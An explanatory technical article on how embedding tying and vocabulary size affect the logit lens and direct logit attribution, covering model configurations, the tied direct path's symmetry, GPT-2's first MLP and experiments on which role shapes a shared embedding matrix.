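# How vocabulary size and embedding tying affect the logit lens and direct logit attribution

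## What do the logit lens and direct logit attribution read, and which models tie their embeddings?

The logit lens and direct logit attribution are methods for studying what happens inside a language model. Each multiplies a vector from inside the network by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score candidates for the next word. The result is a score for each candidate. Neither method needs any training, which is much of the appeal.

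In GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models, that last matrix is the transpose of the one that turns input words into vectors, while most of Meta's Llama models use two separate matrices. The vocabulary the last matrix covers also varies in size, from 32,000 entries in Llama 2 to more than 262,000 in recent Gemma models.

### One token's path through a model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary size, $|V|$, is the number of tokens on the list, which is 50,257 for GPT-2. Given a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

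Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". The token has a number, and the model uses that number to look up a row in the embedding matrix, $W_E$, a table with $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns. The row is a vector of $d$ numbers; in the largest GPT-2, $d$ is 1,600. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position in the text.)

This vector, $h_0$, is the start of the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

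$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}, \dots)$$

The dots stand for the vectors at earlier positions, which the layer's attention heads can read. This is how the vector at "is" gets information about France. The rest of the layer is an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Both methods depend on the addition in the equation. The vector has $d$ numbers at every layer, and its final version is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers added.

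Two steps remain after the last layer, $L$. First comes the final normalisation, which rescales the vector. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the version in Llama and Gemma, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both usually multiply each entry by a learned gain afterwards, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned bias too. Then the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, with $d$ rows and $|V|$ columns, turns the result into one score per token:

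$$z = \mathrm{norm}(h_L)\,W_U, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{|V|} e^{z_k}}$$

The scores $z$ are the logits, and the softmax function on the right turns them into probabilities. Each column of $W_U$ belongs to one token, so the logit of "Paris" is the dot product of the normalised vector with the "Paris" column. This logit is large when the two point in similar directions, and a longer column makes it larger still.

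A few models also apply logit soft-capping before softmax. It replaces each logit $z$ with $c \tanh(z/c)$, which keeps every logit between $-c$ and $c$. With $c = 30$, raw logits of 30 and 60 become about 22.8 and 28.9, so a gap of 30 shrinks to about 6. The order of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities can change a lot.

### The logit lens and what it showed in GPT-2

Nothing in those last steps requires the vector to come from the last layer. Every $h_\ell$ has the same length $d$, so a researcher can pass any of them through the final normalisation and $W_U$, as if the model had stopped there:

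$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this lens in a blog post. Later versions differ a little. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, stop at the logits and leave softmax out, which makes no difference to the ranking of tokens. The plots in the original post used vectors after normalisation but before the learned gain and bias, and that can make a difference, because a gain stretches some coordinates more than others and so can change which token comes out on top.

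The post's main example is the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and about 1.56 billion parameters, run on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In some of the earliest layers, the top-ranked tokens were nonsense. In later layers they became words of the right part of speech or register, and then came closer to the model's output. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens ranked "oreceptor" first for a while before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it ranked "million" first and then a comma. The comma was also the model's final prediction, which was wrong, since the paper has "billion". In most cases, the model's final top token already ranked high by the middle layers.

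The input seemed to vanish after a single layer. By KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the lens's distribution at that point was already closer to the output 47 layers later than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change across the layers, from distributions resembling the input token to ones resembling the output.

Part of that surprise came from how the change was measured. KL divergence is asymmetric, and two readers suggested measuring from the input as well as from the output. Measured from the input, the jump after the input remained but was far smaller. The input token also often kept a fairly high rank, in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, whereas a token that had truly disappeared could have ranked anywhere.

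A test with the word "plasma" is stronger evidence that a word can be absent from the lens's readout at one position while the model still has access to it. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed that prediction only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the model must have carried it from the first occurrence in some form. At that first occurrence, the lens ranked "plasma" strikingly high through the layers. From the start, nostalgebraist offered the lens as a view of only some of what goes on in the network. The evidence was mostly plots from a handful of passages in one model, and the post presents it as an observation that needs explaining.

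The formula also applies to models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) presents a toolkit that runs it on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and illustrates it on Llama 2 7B with the prompt about the capital of France. Wang describes layers 5 to 15 as establishing the general meaning and layers 20 to 30 as determining the specific word. This is a single prompt with no measurement, but Llama 2 does not tie its embeddings, so the example suggests that the lens can produce sensible output without a shared matrix.

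Direct logit attribution applies $W_U$ to the separate parts of the residual stream instead of to their running total. The final vector is the sum of these parts, so a researcher who holds the scale of the final normalisation fixed can split a token's logit into the direct contribution of each component, such as an attention head or an MLP.

### Why developers tie the two matrices

nostalgebraist described GPT-2's matrix as a "dictionary" that converts between tokens and vectors in either direction. For GPT-2 this is literally correct. Its embeddings are tied, which means that

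$$W_U = W_E^{\top}$$

and the row that represents "Paris" as an input is also the column that scores "Paris" as an output. In an untied model, training adjusts the two separately, and nothing forces the two "Paris" vectors to resemble each other.

Lopardo and colleagues trace embedding tying to two 2017 papers, one by Press and Wolf and one by Inan and colleagues. Both papers used recurrent networks, which preceded transformers as language models, and both found that tying saved parameters and lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Developers also give two less firm reasons for tying. A shared matrix may act as a mild regulariser, and it seems natural that reading a word and predicting it should draw on the same knowledge.

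Tying saves one matrix of $|V| \times d$ parameters. A standard transformer layer has roughly $12d^2$ parameters, and bigger models have more layers and a larger $d$, so the embedding and unembedding matrices take up a shrinking share as models grow. In Pythia, a family of untied models from the research group EleutherAI, Lopardo and colleagues report that the two matrices hold 73.4% of the parameters in Pythia-70M, 25.1% in Pythia-410M and 9.2% in Pythia-2.8B. (A sentence in their appendix gives lower figures, over 50% and about 7%, but their own counts support the higher ones, with 51.4 million of the smallest model's 70.4 million parameters in the two matrices.) Tying would cut Pythia-70M to 44.7 million parameters, a saving of more than a third, but would save less than 5% in Pythia-2.8B.

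Large vocabularies, by contrast, favor tying, because an untied model needs a second matrix of the same size. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) puts the input matrix of a model with about 130,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 at 537 million parameters. In a common set-up, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 8.6 gigabytes for that matrix. The case for tying is strongest when a small model has a large vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 tokens and a width of 2,048, so a second matrix would add about 263 million parameters, roughly a fifth of the whole model.

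Tying has a drawback, though, because one matrix has to serve as both the input embedding and the output unembedding. Chung and colleagues reported in 2020 that separate matrices gave better average results on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. Lopardo and colleagues find that the output role mostly shapes the matrix in a tied model. They recommend untying wherever the parameter budget allows, and many developers of larger models already do so, as in DeepSeek-V3.

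### Which models tie

The table covers the models that interpretability researchers use most and newer members of the same families. GPT-Neo is EleutherAI's replication of GPT-3, OPT is an earlier Meta family, BLOOM is a large multilingual model, Qwen is Alibaba's family, and OLMo is a family released with its training code and data. An asterisk marks a row where the tying, vocabulary size or width is the commonly quoted value for that release. Readers can confirm it in the model's configuration file (the list of settings that accompanies the weights).

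| Model | Embeddings | Vocabulary size | Width d | Final normalisation | Logit soft cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest to largest) | tied | 50,257 | 768 to 1,600 | LayerNorm | none |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B* | tied | 50,257 | 2,560 | LayerNorm | none |
| OPT 6.7B* | tied | 50,272 | 4,096 | LayerNorm | none |
| BLOOM 176B* | tied | 250,880 | 14,336 | LayerNorm | none |
| Pythia 2.8B | untied | 50,304 | 2,560 | LayerNorm | none |
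| Llama 2 7B* | untied | 32,000 | 4,096 | RMSNorm | none |
| Llama 3 8B* | untied | 128,256 | 4,096 | RMSNorm | none |
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 128,256 | 2,048 | RMSNorm | none |
| Llama 3.2 3B* | tied | 128,256 | 3,072 | RMSNorm | none |
| Gemma 1 7B* | tied | 256,000 | 3,072 | RMSNorm | none |
| Gemma 2 9B* | tied | 256,000 | 3,584 | RMSNorm | 30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | tied | 262,144 | 2,560 | RMSNorm | none |
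| Gemma 4 E4B | tied | 262,144 | 2,560 | RMSNorm | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B* | tied | 151,936 | 896 to 2,048 | RMSNorm | none |
| Qwen2.5 7B* | untied | 152,064 | 3,584 | RMSNorm | none |
| Qwen3 4B* | tied | 151,936 | 2,560 | RMSNorm | none |
| Qwen3 8B* | untied | 151,936 | 4,096 | RMSNorm | none |
| Qwen3.5 9B* | untied | 248,320 | 4,096 | RMSNorm | none |
| OLMo 1B, February 2024* | tied | 50,304 | 2,048 | LayerNorm, no learned gain | none |
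| OLMo 1B, July 2024* | untied | 50,304 | 2,048 | LayerNorm, no learned gain | none |
| OLMo 2 7B* | untied | 100,352 | 4,096 | RMSNorm | none |

GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, and so do the small Llama 3.2 models, although researchers often say that Llama does not. These small models are popular in interpretability work because they fit on modest hardware. According to the code documentation in PyTorch's *llama3_2_1b* and PyTorch's *llama3_2_3b*, both sizes are tied by default, and a configuration file on Hugging Face has the same setting for a model built on the 1B version. A study that moves from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3 8B therefore changes the tying along with the size.

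Qwen3 has the same split within a single generation. According to Lopardo and colleagues, its 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models tie their embeddings and those from 8B upwards do not. OLMo's developers released one tied and one untied 1B model five months apart, with the same core architecture but different versions of the training data. Qwen3's pattern seems to continue in Qwen3.5. On Hugging Face, the official configuration of the 9B model is untied and that of a small third-party derivative is tied.

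Vocabulary size can also grow a lot within a model family. Llama went from 32,000 tokens to 128,256 between its second and third generations, and Qwen went from about 152,000 to 248,320 between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Qwen3.6 kept the larger vocabulary. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Architectural Comparison*, lists the same vocabulary size and a width of 2,048 for both Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

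Some of these totals include padding, extra rows that developers add so that the matrix divides evenly across hardware. For example, Lopardo and colleagues give Pythia's vocabulary as 50,257, but the savings they calculate from the released weights match 50,304 rows. The extra columns of $W_U$ don't correspond to real tokens, but the logit lens still computes logits for them.

The use of soft-capping follows no trend across these models. It is off in the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*, but the default Gemma 4 settings that Facebook Research documents for the E4B model have a cap of 30, as does a copy of a larger, 60-layer Gemma 4 model on Hugging Face. Anyone comparing probabilities between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 has to decide whether to apply the cap at intermediate layers, and should report the choice.

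In the newest models, tying covers less of the input than it used to. Gemma 4 E4B ties its main embedding and unembedding matrices, which have about 671 million entries each. But it also has a second input table, with 256 numbers for every token at each of its 42 layers, or about 2.8 billion entries in total, and $W_U$ shares none of them. Multimodal models such as Gemma 4 12B, announced in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*), also take in images, and at image positions the residual stream starts from something other than a row of $W_E$.

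TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (4 December 2026) mentions that Alibaba's latest open model has "additional n-gram embeddings" on top of its 35 billion parameters. Kellogg (2026) explains in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* that at each position the model takes the last two tokens and the last three, hashes each group in eight ways, and uses the sixteen results to pick rows of 128 numbers from a table of 20.5 billion parameters. The rows are joined into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which feeds into attention. Whether or not its embeddings are tied, such a model has a large route from input tokens into the network that bypasses the ordinary embedding matrix.

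### A difference in the readout or in the computation?

Suppose a researcher runs the logit lens on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B with the same factual question. The right answer becomes the top-ranked token two thirds of the way through Llama's layers, but only near the end of Gemma's. This gap could come from the readout rather than from when each model works out the answer. Gemma's unembedding matrix $W_U$ is tied to its input embedding and Llama's is not, and the right answer has to outrank about twice as many tokens in Gemma. Gemma's middle layers might represent the answer just as early as Llama's, but in a direction that $W_U$ does not turn into a high logit for the right token.

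This can happen in principle. In 2020, nostalgebraist gave the example of a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its input by an arbitrary amount and accounts for the rotation in everything it does next. No information is lost and the final output is the same, but the logit lens would show gibberish at every layer in between. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector as it is, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason involves tying, and both apply to most untied models too.

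Tying applies throughout training, so it can also affect what the layers learn. The two models would then differ in their computation, but because of a decision about parameter count that has little to do with how either model handles facts. A comparison between models has to separate such differences from those that the output matrix alone could produce in the logit lens or direct logit attribution.

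## What does tying change inside a model?

Tying most clearly affects the direct path, which runs from the input embedding to the logits without passing through any layer. Every model described above has such a path because the residual stream is a sum that includes the original embedding.

### The direct path with separate matrices

Leave the final normalisation aside for now. Write $e_i$ for the row of $W_E$ that belongs to token $i$, and $u_j$ for the column of $W_U$ that scores token $j$. When the current token is $i$, the direct path adds $e_i \cdot u_j$ to the logit of $j$. For all pairs at once, this gives

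$$D = W_E W_U, \qquad D_{ij} = e_i \cdot u_j$$

which is a table with a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible next token. With GPT-2's vocabulary it has about 2.5 billion entries. A row depends only on the current token, so the most useful thing the table can hold is bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow each other token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this point in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. (They treat vectors as columns, so they write the product as $W_U W_E$.) Such a model does best when $D$ approximates the logarithm of the bigram probabilities. In a model with layers, other components predict part of those statistics, and the direct path tends to fill in what they miss. Their example is that "Obama" often follows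 "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict. They also warn that the name "unembedding" is misleading, since there is no reason to expect $W_U$ to invert $W_E$. An inverse would return the current token, but the model has to predict the next one.

The table's rank is at most $d$, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, so its 50,257 rows are all combinations of at most 768 patterns and can only approximate many individual scores. Within that limit, separate embedding and unembedding matrices allow a pair of tokens to have different scores in each order. The score for "Obama" after "Barack" can be high while the score for "Barack" after "Obama" is low.

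Untied models use some of this freedom. Elhage and colleagues normalised the two matrices, joined them and looked for their main directions of variation. Both matrices used some of these directions, and only one used others. Lopardo and colleagues measured the difference more directly by comparing each token's input vector with its output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so on average the two vectors are almost perpendicular. In a tied model, the similarity is 1 by definition.

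### The direct path with a shared matrix

With $W_U = W_E^{\top}$, the table becomes

$$D = W_E W_E^{\top}, \qquad D_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

and $D_{ij} = D_{ji}$, so "Barack" favours "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" favours "Barack". The diagonal entry $D_{ii}$ is the squared length of $e_i$, which is usually the largest number in its row. By default, then, each token predicts itself.

Another token $j$ can beat $i$ in $i$'s own row, but only if $e_j$ is longer than $e_i$ and points in a similar enough direction. If all the vectors had the same length, it could never happen. Nor can two tokens each prefer the other to themselves, because

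$$\|e_i\|^2 + \|e_j\|^2 - 2\, e_i \cdot e_j = \|e_i - e_j\|^2 \ge 0$$

and so the two self-scores always add up to at least as much as the two cross-scores.

Suppose that $d = 2$ and that the input vectors are $(2, 0)$ for "Barack" and $(1, 2)$ for "Obama". With tied embeddings, the self-scores are $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$ and $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and both cross-scores are $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 2$. The untied column of the table below uses the same input vectors, but the output vectors are $(0, -1)$ for "Barack" and $(2, -1)$ for "Obama".

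| Current token → next token | Score, tied | Score, untied |
|---|---|---|
| Barack → Barack | 4 | 0 |
| Barack → Obama | 2 | 4 |
| Obama → Barack | 2 | −2 |
| Obama → Obama | 5 | 0 |

The untied version predicts "Obama" after "Barack" with no layers, but the tied version needs a layer to change the residual stream first. If some layer adds $(-1, 1.5)$ to the residual stream at "Barack", the vector there becomes $(1, 1.5)$. "Obama" then scores $1 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 4$ and "Barack" scores $1 \times 2 + 1.5 \times 0 = 2$. In a vocabulary of just these two tokens, that raises the probability of "Obama" from 12% to 88%.

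Without layers, a tied model could not learn the order of the two words at all. Let $Z_i$ be the softmax denominator when the current token is $i$. If such a model, still without normalisation, generates text for long enough, token $i$ appears in proportion to $Z_i$, and $j$ follows it with probability $e^{D_{ij}}/Z_i$. The pair "$i\,j$" therefore appears in proportion to $e^{D_{ij}}$. Since $D_{ij} = D_{ji}$ in a tied model, it would write "Obama Barack" as often as "Barack Obama". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) credits Elhage and colleagues with showing that a tied zero-layer transformer cannot model bigrams perfectly.

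Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, makes the same complaint about tying in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, with the example that " The" often follows a full stop, while a full stop rarely follows " The". The complaint holds exactly for the direct path. For the whole model it is much weaker, as one layer is enough to break the symmetry, and Nanda accepts that tying doesn't much affect performance. (The glossary also lists GPT-Neo as untied, which is a mistake.)

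The final normalisation divides every score in a row by the same number, which preserves the order within the row but breaks the exact equality between $D_{ij}$ and $D_{ji}$. A learned bias adds a fixed amount to each next token's logit, whatever the current token is. Neither lets the model store which of two particular words comes first.

Researchers who check these properties in GPT-2 may find that the loaded $W_E$ and $W_U$ don't match, even though the model's original weights are tied. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), a study of several GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, attributes this to the library it uses, TransformerLens, which folds the learned scale of the final LayerNorm into $W_U$ and then centres $W_U$ so that its mean is zero. The library processes $W_E$ differently because no final normalisation comes before it. These changes don't affect the model's probabilities.

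### Does a token really predict itself?

In GPT-2, decoding the raw embedding before any layer has run gives a distribution close to one that puts all its probability on the input token, as nostalgebraist noted in *interpreting GPT*. In a tied model, whatever is left of the input embedding raises the logit of the token the model has just read. Text seldom repeats a token immediately, which helps to explain the sharp change after the first layer that puzzled nostalgebraist. In BLOOM and OPT, two other tied families, the input token often remains visible in the logit lens for longer.

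GPT-Neo is an exception. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a blog post about how a GPT-Neo model works out which of two people a sentence refers to, reports that the model's embeddings share a large constant offset. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has length 11, which leaves a component of length about 3 to distinguish one token from another. The average cosine similarity between tokens is 0.93, and it falls to 0.0024 once the mean is subtracted.

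With these values, $e_i \cdot e_j$ depends mostly on the size of $e_j$'s component along the shared direction and hardly at all on $i$. Decoding a raw GPT-Neo embedding therefore returns the token with the longest vector, whatever the input was. Like GPT-2's, GPT-Neo's table of dot products is symmetric and every diagonal entry is large, but its off-diagonal entries are large too. Self-prediction therefore depends on how the embeddings are arranged as well as on tying.

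A large diagonal can make word vectors worse in models that have no layers between the two matrices to correct it. Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, is one such model. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) tied its two matrices and compared the vectors with human judgments of how closely words are related. On the MEN benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.66 for the usual input vectors, 0.61 for the output vectors and 0.50 for the tied ones. On Verb-143, the correlations were 0.41, 0.34 and 0.12, in the same order.

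Press and Wolf use an argument from Goldberg and Levy to explain why tying harms word2vec's skip-gram model. A word seldom appears next to itself, so the model has to give it a low score as its own neighbor. In a tied model, that score is the squared length of the word's vector, so training can lower it only by shrinking the vector. Tying also makes the scores between words symmetric, but this should do little harm because skip-gram predicts the words on both sides of a given word. A word's score with itself is therefore the more likely cause. Press and Wolf argue that language models escape this problem because the layers between the input and output embeddings separate their two roles.

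### The first MLP in GPT-2

If the layers have to fix the direct path, the first layer's MLP (called MLP0, counting from zero) is a natural place to do it, because its input is still largely the current token's embedding. MLP0 can therefore work as a lookup table that adds a particular vector for each token, such as $(-1, 1.5)$ for "Barack". Each later layer then receives the corrected vector.

The reader who spotted GPT-Neo's offset holds roughly this view and describes GPT-2's MLP0 as basically part of the embedding. The same reader reports informally that removing MLP0 ruins GPT-2's performance, while removing any other single MLP does not.

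McDougall and colleagues give firmer evidence from GPT-2 Small. Earlier studies had found that later components often rely more on MLP0's output than on the embedding itself to identify the token at a position. McDougall and colleagues therefore define a token's "effective embedding" as MLP0's output for that token when attention is switched off, so that no other token can influence it. They use it in place of $W_E$ to study how attention heads recognise tokens.

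To justify stopping at MLP0, they ran GPT-2 Small on 3,000 documents and subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 added its output. The average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model predicted text very slightly better with the embedding removed. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with first finding this result.

This deletion removes the direct path and stops every later layer from reading the raw embedding. The loss would have risen noticeably if GPT-2 Small made much use of either. The experiment does not show whether MLP0 cancels the embedding or outweighs it. If MLP0 cancelled the embedding by writing its negative, the deletion would leave that negative behind and bias the model against repeating the current token. Such a bias might raise the loss only slightly, because repeats are rare.

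It also leaves open whether tying is the reason, because McDougall and colleagues did not run the same test on an untied model. They say only that the model's shared matrix "may change how it learns certain tasks".

### Untied models rely on their first MLP too

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained models of both kinds for the smallest subnetwork that could make bigram predictions on its own. They kept the trained weights fixed and learned which ones to set to zero, but never zeroed the embeddings or normalisation parameters. They scored each subnetwork by correlating its surprisal at each token (the negative log-probability it gave that token) with the surprisal from real bigram counts.

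In every GPT-2 and Pythia model they tried, up to about a billion parameters, they found a subnetwork with a correlation above 0.95. About 10 million parameters were enough to reach the plateau, whatever the size of the model. In the models they examined in detail, the first MLP held more of these parameters than any other attention or MLP layer, both in GPT-2 and in Pythia, which is untied.

They also tested the trained embeddings with every attention and MLP weight set to zero, which leaves only the direct path and the final normalisation. In another test, they put a fitted linear map between the two matrices.

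| Model | Embeddings | Direct path alone | With a fitted linear map | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, retrained | tied | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 |
| Pythia 160M | untied | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | untied | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 |

The untied models can store bigrams in the direct path, but their direct paths match real bigrams no better than GPT-2's does. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' account, in which the direct path represents only what the other components leave over. A correlation ignores any constant shift or change of scale, so it can be fairly high even when most of the probability is on the wrong token. This is how GPT-2 can have a fairly high correlation even though its raw embeddings decode to the input token.

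The first layer changes the residual stream in much the same way in both families. For each layer, Chang and Bergen fitted one linear map from that layer's vectors to the input embeddings and another to the final vectors, then measured each map's median rotation angle. The angle is larger when the two representations are further apart.

| Model | Angle to the input, before → after the first layer | Angle to the output, before → after the first layer |
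|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (tied), full model | 0.0° → 56.2° | 70.5° → 46.3° |
| Pythia 160M (untied), bigram subnetwork only | 0.0° → 47.0° | 68.5° → 34.5° |

The full Pythia 160M also turns sharply towards its output at the first layer. In GPT-2 large, the angle to the output is 70.5° before any layer has run, even though the model's input and output vectors come from the same matrix. At "Barack", the stream starts from the "Barack" vector and has to end near the "Obama" vector, and sharing a matrix does not bring those two vectors closer together.

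When Chang and Bergen ran their search on models with random weights, the first MLP again held the largest share. The search itself may therefore favour early layers, perhaps because gradients are larger there, which is a reason not to read too much into where the subnetworks sit. But the weights it selects in trained models do matter, because removing a bigram subnetwork badly damaged predictions, while removing a random one of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

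Early layers in any transformer seem to turn the current token into a first guess at the next one. Tying probably adds to this work in GPT-2, because the first layer starts from a vector that strongly predicts the current token. No one has yet measured how much tying adds. A good test would be to repeat the deletion experiment on two models that differ only in tying.

Attention heads may also do some of the correcting, alongside the first MLP. *Copy Suppression* mainly studies an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When the model is about to predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why such "negative heads" form, one of which is that they could be offsetting the large diagonal of a tied direct path. The strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT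 models, all of which are tied. But negative heads also appear in untied models, which this explanation cannot account for. The layer 10 head also tends not to suppress function words such as "of" and "the", whose vectors in GPT-2 Small are shorter than average and so have small diagonal entries. That fits the explanation, but McDougall and colleagues point out that it fits the other two as well. They propose checking early in training whether tokens at these heads mostly attend to themselves.

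### Which role shapes the shared matrix?

Press and Wolf asked whether a tied matrix becomes more like an input matrix or an output matrix. Their 2017 conference paper is one of the two behind the modern practice of tying, though they note that Mnih and Hinton had already tied the matrices in a 2009 model without explaining why.

Their argument starts from how training updates each vector. Let $h$ be the final vector, $p_k$ the probability that the model gives token $k$, and $t$ the correct next token. In an untied model, the gradient of the loss for one prediction is

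$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_k} = \begin{cases} (p_k - 1)\,h & k = t \\ p_k\,h & k \neq t \end{cases}$$

for the output vectors. Every output vector therefore changes at every step. On the input side, only the vector of the current token changes. Tying adds the two gradients together, so for a single prediction all the shared vectors but one receive nothing except an output update. For the current token, the output update is usually small, since the model rarely expects a repeat, and the input update matters more. Press and Wolf concluded that a tied matrix should end up closer to the output matrix of an untied model.

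They tested this on two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. For each matrix, they measured how similar every pair of words was, then correlated those similarities between matrices. The tied matrix had a correlation of 0.65 with the untied output matrix in the small model and 0.77 in the large one. Its correlations with the untied input matrix were 0.31 and 0.45.

Tying also improved the models. On Penn Treebank, a standard news dataset, the large LSTM's test perplexity fell from 78.4 to 74.3, while its training perplexity rose from 37.8 to 48.5, a sign of less overfitting. In the small model, tying alone lowered test perplexity only from 114.5 to 112.4. Press and Wolf then added a matrix just before the output, with a penalty to keep its values small, so that the model could adapt the shared vectors for use at the output. With this matrix, the small model's test perplexity was 111.7 untied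 and 100.9 tied. The matrix did not help the large models.

### The same question in transformers

The update argument applies less well to modern training. Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B with about 2 million tokens per step and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so each token occurs about 40 times per step on average. Most of the common tokens therefore also get an input update at every step. Whether the output role still has more influence on the tied matrix needs to be measured.

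Lopardo and colleagues compared the embedding matrix of a tied model with the input and output matrices of a similar untied model, for several such pairs. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so comparing their matrices directly is meaningless, and all the cross-model similarities were near zero. They therefore fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other and averaged the cosine similarity between each token's mapped vector and its counterpart. They also counted how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both matrices, a measure that also works for models of different widths.

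| Tied model / untied model | Measure | Tied vs untied output | Tied vs untied input | Untied input vs untied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | cosine similarity | 0.719 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| OLMo-1B / OLMo-1B-0724 | shared neighbours | 0.733 | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | cosine similarity | 0.637 | 0.507 | 0.518 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | shared neighbours | 0.408 | 0.372 | 0.611 |
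| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-8B | shared neighbours | 0.710 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

In all five rows, the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix. The gap is wide for OLMo and Qwen3. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, it almost disappears on the second measure, and on that measure Pythia's input and output matrices are more similar to each other than either is to GPT-Neo's tied matrix.

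The models in each pair differ in more than tying. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the data, GPT-Neo and Pythia come from different model families, and Qwen3-8B is twice the size of Qwen3-4B. But these differences affect both comparisons in a table row, and it is hard to see why newer data or a larger model would make the output matrix more similar to the tied matrix and the input matrix less similar. Together with the LSTM results, this is good evidence that a tied matrix is mostly an output matrix.

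### Do larger gradients explain it?

Lopardo and colleagues think the cause is that the output side sends larger gradients early in training. In untied models, the output matrix does move faster. After 20,000 steps of training OLMo-1B-0724, the average cosine similarity between a token's vector and its random starting point was about 0.56 in the output matrix and 0.87 in the input matrix. They also trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and measured each side's gradients separately for the first 1,000 steps. The output side supplied about 70% of the total gradient norm and the input side about 30%.

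To test whether this imbalance is the cause, they trained another tied OLMo-1B with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, they compared both tied models with OLMo-1B-0724 at the same point in its training:

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gradients | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

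Both similarities moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly. In shorter runs of 1,000 steps, doubling the input gradients left the similarity to the output matrix at 0.197, and multiplying them by ten lowered it to 0.190. The similarity to the input matrix rose from 0.172 to 0.173 in both cases.

These input similarities are close to what chance would give. For two random matrices with $|V|$ rows and $d$ columns, the best rotation of one onto the other produces an average cosine similarity of about

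$$\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac{d}{|V|}}$$

which is 0.17 for OLMo-1B, with $d = 2{,}048$ and $|V| = 50{,}304$. At step 1,000, then, the tied matrix has no measurable resemblance to the untied input matrix, with or without the intervention. Even at step 10,000 the untied input matrix is still mostly its random starting values, so it is a poor standard for what a matrix shaped by the input role would look like. The scores for the finished OLMo models do not have this problem. By a similar calculation, chance would give about 0.20 for a fitted linear map, well below 0.525 and 0.719.

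If the input side normally supplies 30% of the gradient norm, multiplying its gradient by five should raise its share to about 68%, roughly reversing the imbalance. The real share could differ, since the two sides may respond to the change during training. But even with this change, the tied matrix stayed much closer to the untied output matrix, at 0.369 against 0.222. If gradient size were the main cause, reversing the imbalance should have had a much larger effect.

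Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the balance of gradients determines which role dominates, but their experiment supports only the weaker claim that it has some influence. They trained one model per setting and acknowledge that they could not do statistical tests across runs, so it is unclear how much of a change of 0.006 or 0.015 could come from the random seed alone. The direction of the gradients may matter more than their size. Gradients from the output role push toward much the same goal throughout training, which is to separate likely next tokens from unlikely ones, whereas gradients from the input role depend on early layers that are still changing.

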